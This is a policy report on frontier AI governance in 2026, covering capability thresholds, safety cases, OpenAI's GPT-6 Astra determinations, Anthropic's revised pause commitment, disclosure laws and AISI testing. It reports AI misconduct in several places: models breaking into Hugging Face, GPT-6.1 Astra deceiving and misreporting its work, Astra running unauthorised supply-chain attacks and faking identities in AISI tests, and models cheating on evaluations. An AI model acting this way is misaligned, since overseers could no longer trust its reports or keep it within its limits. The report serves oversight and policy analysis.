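The lag between leading and open-weight models also affects how often a company should test, because a company that waits six months between tests might discover a capability after open-weight models already have it. If the same lag applies to time horizons, and these double every four months, the best open-weight model would have a horizon of about 12 hours when the leading model reached 24.

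Open-weight models' overall lag may not hold for a particular danger. For example, an open-weight model could be further behind in cyberattacks than in mathematics. A company deciding whether to delay would therefore need to test these models on the danger in question.

### Who decides inside a company

At OpenAI, staff report on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the advisory group and the committee "may" be involved in its determinations at each stage, so it is unclear which determinations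 they see.

At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and the company collects criticism from other staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

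If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This safeguard is sensible because any company could use that argument to justify almost any risk.

Executives have good reasons to keep the decision, since they know the product and its security and can act quickly. But they are also responsible for the company's revenue, and advisers at OpenAI can't overrule them. Anthropic's scaling officer has to approve the report alongside the chief executive, so might be able to block a release, but the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs.

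Under METR's template, a committee and a third-party organisation make the final decision on which capabilities the developer has ruled out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an outside organisation that power.

Anthropic gives its staff some means to object. It shares each full risk report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. A breach report about the scaling officer must go to at least one board member. These measures make it harder for executives to misrepresent the evidence, although executives still make the decision.

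### Safety cases and precautionary determinations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show why the risk is acceptable before release. When a company relies only on thresholds, a release goes ahead unless testers find a dangerous capability.

In METR's template, a developer can base a safety case on inability (the model can't cause the harm), control (monitoring and restricted access would stop it) or alignment (the model wouldn't try). If a model fails the early stages of a network attack, inability may be enough. Once the model can complete the attack, the developer has to rely on control and alignment, where the evidence is usually weaker. A capable model may find a gap in the controls or recognise a test of its alignment.

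In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal did not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

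Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its policy once listed the controls required at each future level of capability, but the company found such lists too rigid and now asks for a "strong argument" instead. An argument can fit a particular model much better than a general list can, but it is harder to check, and Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a safety case. Reviewers would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence about itself.

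If a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a capability but hasn't shown that the model has it, the developer can make a precautionary determination, which means treating the model as having reached the threshold. This lets the developer act on a few days' evidence and removes the advantage of leaving a test inconclusive.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responds when its monitoring system detects that one of its own models has probably violated a critical security boundary. Staff from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

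When a company takes precautions against a capability its model doesn't have, it interrupts useful work and its safeguards obstruct legitimate users. A company could also say for years that it "cannot rule out" a capability without ever running the harder tests that would settle the question.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

OpenAI made a precautionary determination about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and replaced that determination with a definite one less than four weeks later. The company was already tightening security after a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

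- 7 August: OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run remained on hold.
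- 28 August: OpenAI restarted the large run under new security requirements.
- 1 September: OpenAI determined that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also judged the safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work.
- 20 September: The research model in training reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.
- 28 September: OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

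The evidence for the September determination began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

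Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the published evidence covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also describes the assessments as "expert-led" without making clear how much the experts helped. The company may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen to be cautious because some doubt remained. An outsider could not have reached the same decision from the published results alone.

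OpenAI judged its safeguards ready 25 days after the first warning, much sooner than the two months in the worked example. It had a head start because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a released model as High in that domain. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jailbreaks still get past the refusals 8.5% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse and sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. At first, it let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work, and it planned to give defenders wider access later.

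It is hard to tell how much the threshold slowed OpenAI. In August the company said it was slowing down because of both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. In September it wrote that the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to secure its training systems. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been under the new kind of monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. So OpenAI was responding at least partly to a failure that the thresholds had not prevented.

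OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, not because it had crossed a capability threshold. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a hazard, so the decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a good product for safety.

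OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the work was under way. OpenAI said that day only that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November it described reviews at each stage, but in a blog post rather than a new edition of the framework.

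OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, doesn't fill the gap, because it says OpenAI will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks. The published thresholds therefore still date from 2025, while the company's practice has changed considerably. OpenAI could more easily abandon a practice described only in a post than one written into its framework.

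### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that unconditional promise.

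Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a press statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

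Anthropic's current policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own protections are not yet as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

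These conditions will usually be hard to verify, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether one applies. The promise also lapses in the most dangerous situation, a close race against careless competitors.

Critics answer that a safety commitment is most valuable when it is hard to keep. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. They also ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before finding out whether a pause would have left the field to less careful rivals.

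Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause. If open-weight models trail by about four months, a company that paused for a year could not prevent a capability from becoming available elsewhere. But the old promise also protected people from Anthropic's own models, which thieves or malicious customers could misuse regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days suggest that a company can pause briefly and remain competitive. The old promise, however, might have required a much longer pause, because it tied any restart to safeguards that perhaps nobody yet knows how to build.

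One company's restraint could also make it easier for another to slow down. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, release no new top model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic's conditional promises could support this kind of mutual restraint if each company could see what the other was doing.

The conditions became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met, based on the models it expected to build. If such a model is imminent, Anthropic has promised to delay as long as it has a clear lead. The decision therefore depends on how close Anthropic believes its competitors are, and it has not promised to delay when it is unsure.

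## What developers must disclose, and to whom

Anthropic's promise to delay depends on facts about its own and its rivals' models that outsiders mostly can't see. Until recently, each company chose how much of this evidence to share. California and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of it, and New York will from January 2027. Much of what they must disclose goes to a regulator in confidence.

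### Three audiences

The public, including researchers and journalists, needs enough information to tell whether a company's monitoring plan could work and whether the company is following it. That requires the exact thresholds, the indicators for each, the scores that would cause concern, the effort put into elicitation, and the dates of tests and determinations. People also need the old versions of the plan to see when a company has moved a threshold.

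A regulator that receives information in confidence can also ask for full test results, records of individual attempts, and assessments of models that only staff are using. It needs to know where the safeguards are weak, including which jailbreaks still work on the model. A company would be unwise to publish those jailbreaks, but nobody can judge the safeguards properly without knowing about them.

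Some details, such as the exact laboratory steps on which a model gave correct advice, are too dangerous to include in an ordinary filing. Officials with security clearances can examine these details and combine them with intelligence the company doesn't have, such as whether any group is trying to make the relevant weapon. The California and New York laws don't create a special channel for classified evidence, but both let state officials share the incident reports they receive with other parts of government.

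### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

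A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from models used internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. It can include these in a system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

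SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Faster AI research isn't on this list, so the AI research threshold that Anthropic declared met in November falls under the law only if the acceleration creates a risk of one of the listed harms.

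New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says an amendment brought it closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue. Many clauses in the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, match California's almost word for word, but a few changes make it stricter. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and add reporting requirements.

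California's definitions are harder to update. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update them, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. If more efficient training lets developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, lawmakers will have to amend the law to cover them.

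*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, identifies incident reporting as a marked difference between the California and New York laws. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

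These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition, which is narrow in both states. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. OpenAI may not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July under these rules, because nobody is known to have died or been hurt. The break-in could still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", but a company's lawyers could dispute the meaning of that phrase well past the 15-day deadline.

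For models used only inside the company, both states require large developers to send a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk every three months. Developers can set a different reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the office must agree to it. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, time horizons would double between one summary and the next. Neither law says how often the company must carry out the assessment itself.

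### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act itself doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework.

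The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show it another way. Signatories write a framework with tiers of risk and estimate when their models will go beyond the highest tier they have reached. They give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They need to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

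Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. It includes all relevant evaluation results, how testers elicited and scored the model's performance, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples can reveal a weak prompt or faulty scoring, but they are far too few to estimate a success rate. A reviewer with this report could assess a company's testing much better than one who had only the summaries that California requires.

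The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, though the AI Office may discuss the matter with the company first. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must provide and by when, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It doesn't have to publish its requests, so a company might change its conduct in response without the public knowing why.

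The EU's rules are weaker for models that never reach customers, because they mainly cover models placed on the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess risks throughout development, but the Code has no equivalent of California's quarterly summary for models in internal use. A company that automated its research with a model it never sold might have to tell California more about it than the Commission.

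CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's approach, describes disagreements over definitions and scope as a common obstacle to legislation. The main differences are:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
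| Published plan | Safety framework | Safety framework, described "in detail" | None under the Act; the Code requires a summary where necessary |
| Reported at or before release | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Notice to the Commission; under the Code, a detailed report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | No separate regular report |
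| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Staff who report | Protection for staff who work on these risks; anonymous internal channel | None in the Act | EU whistleblower rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

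The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California might cost such a company less than delaying a launch by a day. In both states, these penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

### Staff who report

An employee may be the only person outside a company's leadership who knows that it skipped a test or misreported a result. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or the responsible managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation. In court, the employee must show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would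 have taken the same action even without the report.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company shares the reports with its directors and officers, except those accused in them.

This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. The protection for safety employees also does not apply if they take the information to a journalist.

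MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from the final version of its law. This omission is serious because a regulator that receives only summaries has few other ways to find out when a summary is misleading.

### "Trust but verify"

The ideas behind SB 53 come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (10 November 2026), explains how to put the approach into practice. They write that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to generate evidence that helps lawmakers make that choice.

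The approach relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Companies choose their own thresholds, tests and responses. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the confidential reports, must review incident reports, but the law doesn't require anyone to review the summaries about internal use. It also doesn't give the state a right to test a model or inspect a company's records routinely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the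 Attorney General's suspicions.

The law's text largely supports this objection, but a company that lies still takes a legal risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so the Attorney General could seek them in a lawsuit.

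Singer and colleagues say California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better assurance that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The narrow definition of an incident makes it even harder to ensure that the government learns enough, and the law's list of catastrophic harms does little to address automated AI research. Singer and colleagues also say California must still decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

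The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before moving, but people who advise on these rules often go on to work for the organisations that follow or enforce them.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety plans or test results. In September the heads of several companies signed an accord with President Trump, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

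The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) builds on California's law and corrects several of its weaknesses:

- A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which California's revenue test could miss.
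- If a company redacts a published document, it has to send the Commerce Department the full version.
- Loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours.
- The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies again on each day that the violation continues.

One weakness of the bill is that it lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the department couldn't adjust to more efficient training.

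Lawmakers disagree most about whether the bill should override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A single national standard would spare companies from preparing different reports for different states, but it would stop states from strengthening the rules if Congress was slow to update them. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective. Its full text was not yet available on 25 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

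Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that incident. The bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the break-in by proposing new rules on containing models for the FRONTIER Act.

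None of these bills is likely to pass soon. In September, the FRONTIER Act was pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, which could lead to a stricter bill. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

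### What a reader can reconstruct

A system card can satisfy SB 53 with brief summaries. The law doesn't require a company to publish the number of attempts, the harness, the computing budget or the score that would have changed its decision. OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities go beyond what the law requires, and they show how much a reader can learn even then.

The indicators are fairly clear. OpenAI described its exploit tests well enough that an outsider with sufficient access to the model could build similar tests and check whether the results agreed.

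The elicitation is harder to judge because OpenAI did not make clear how much experts helped with the attacks on a browser and an operating system. One version of its Critical threshold requires the model to work without human intervention. The attacks are strong evidence that Astra met this condition if the experts chose the targets and then watched, but much weaker evidence if they suggested a way forward whenever the model got stuck.

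A reader can't fully reconstruct the determination because OpenAI didn't say how many hardened systems count as "many" in its threshold. The reader has to trust OpenAI's judgment that the evidence was sufficient.

These omissions do limited harm when a company concludes that its model is dangerous and adds safeguards, but they are more serious when it concludes that a model is below a threshold. A reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test was weak. In a close case, such as Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5 and novel weapons, a reader would learn more from the number of attempts and the point where the model failed than from the verdict.

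A report on a single model can also miss a change in the company as a whole. Someone who read only Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 would not have learned that the company was about to declare its AI research threshold met.

### Reasons to withhold

Companies have a strong case for withholding details that would directly help someone cause harm, such as a model's correct advice on making a pathogen. For this reason, Anthropic withheld details of most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. It could still publish how many working exploits the model produced, because that number is much less useful to an attacker than the exploits themselves.

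Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, because later models may train on the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. This gives developers a good reason to keep questions private, but less reason to hide the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. A company could train its model to score just below that threshold whether or not the threshold is public.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern if a description of the harness or training would help a competitor. Competitors learn much less from the wording of a threshold, the date of a determination or the number of attempts. A company that withholds these as trade secrets should have to explain how a competitor could use them.

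Who should receive information, and when, depends on the kind of information. Companies can publish summaries of tests whose questions must stay private, and can release details of software flaws once those flaws are fixed. The FRONTIER Act would let a company postpone its public report on a model it deploys confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment. Companies can give the most sensitive results to a regulator, but this helps only if the regulator's staff can understand the results and protect them from theft.

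Someone also has to check whether a redaction is justified. Under SB 53, the company decides what to remove and describes what kind of information it removed and why. The FRONTIER Act would let federal and participating state officials challenge redactions in independent assessors' reports on the largest developers, and the Commerce Department would have to decide each challenge within 30 days. This would make it harder for a company to remove an embarrassing result by claiming that publishing it would endanger the public.

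### Do publication duties weaken plans?

Critics of publication duties can point out that these duties give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it doesn't say how strict the framework must be. A company that promises to test every three months risks a penalty if it is late, and it can greatly reduce that risk by promising only to test "regularly".

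Companies were already weakening their plans before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI removed two of its four risk levels in April 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found unexplained weakening at several companies that year. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, soon after the law took effect. That timing seems to support the criticism, but Anthropic gave competition and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

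Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If the state enforces only the compliance framework, the threat of a penalty does little to explain why Anthropic weakened the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a separate framework for its EU duties. Separate documents may let companies retain ambitious voluntary promises, but those promises are then harder to enforce.

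Researchers could test the criticism by scoring each company's documents from before and after January 2026 with the criteria Stelling and colleagues used. If the duty made the documents vaguer, specific promises should have disappeared mainly from legally enforceable documents and at companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. If voluntary policies or smaller companies' plans became equally vague, competition would be a more likely explanation.

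Until someone does this, the evidence that publication duties weaken plans is thin. The duty also has the clear benefit that a company that might have published nothing now has to write a plan and explain any material change to it. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum requirements for the plan. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write such requirements, and New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail.

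## Testing by governments

Disclosure laws mostly give officials documents that companies write about their own models. Some governments also test the models directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most. The United States has a small testing centre in its Commerce Department and, since June 2026, has had plans for a classified cyber test led by its security agencies.

### What a government adds and what it lacks

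Government testers can use knowledge that companies don't have. AISI says a particular strength of state evaluators is that they can bring national security information into their tests. AISI built its newest attack range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and government specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the range's defences.

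Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a small simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 76% to 100%, so the new models' success was not due to luck. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

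AISI listed many limitations when it published the result. A fault in the range let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test shows little about their ability to break in from outside. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably take over any hardened organisation.

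A government can also compare models from different companies. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. A developer testing only its own models could have mistaken this for a problem specific to them. The same month, AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company could consider this gap when deciding whether to hold back a model with dangerous cyber skills.

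A government institute doesn't lose revenue if its findings delay a launch, but it may still have political reasons to please the industry or the government in power.

Most government testers lack legal power. The European Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's consent, but AISI relies on voluntary agreements. AISI also doesn't approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. In October the UK government announced plans to change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that officials learn of serious AI incidents and near misses and can review them (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Learning of incidents would not give officials a right to test a model before release.

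AISI's access to new models looked fragile in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, and AISI's director wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had been able to use the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that Politico relied on two anonymous sources.

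The US then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

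Funding also limits government testing. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has lost staff, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español. A single developer can spend far more than $10 million on testing one generation of models.

### From access agreement to published result

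AISI first reaches an agreement with the developer. It has continuing collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it announced an expanded collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a new one with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI cannot test every system, so in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models.

The developer then gives AISI access, usually before release. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off some of the filters that ordinary users face, including classifiers that block cyberattacks. Its staff run the tests and read the records of what the model did. They share their findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen the safeguards.

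AISI often skips the last step, publication. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had tested 22 models, whose names it withheld, and had published only two detailed evaluations. AISI has published considerably more since then. Developers may be more willing to share an unreleased model if a bad result can stay private, but outsiders then can't tell whether AISI found nothing wrong with a model, found a problem that the developer fixed, or never tested it.

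AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment to test its propensity to attack simulated targets outside the task without being told to.

In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack outside them.

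Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked first. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

By contrast, OpenAI reported in its system card for Astra that, in its own tests, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

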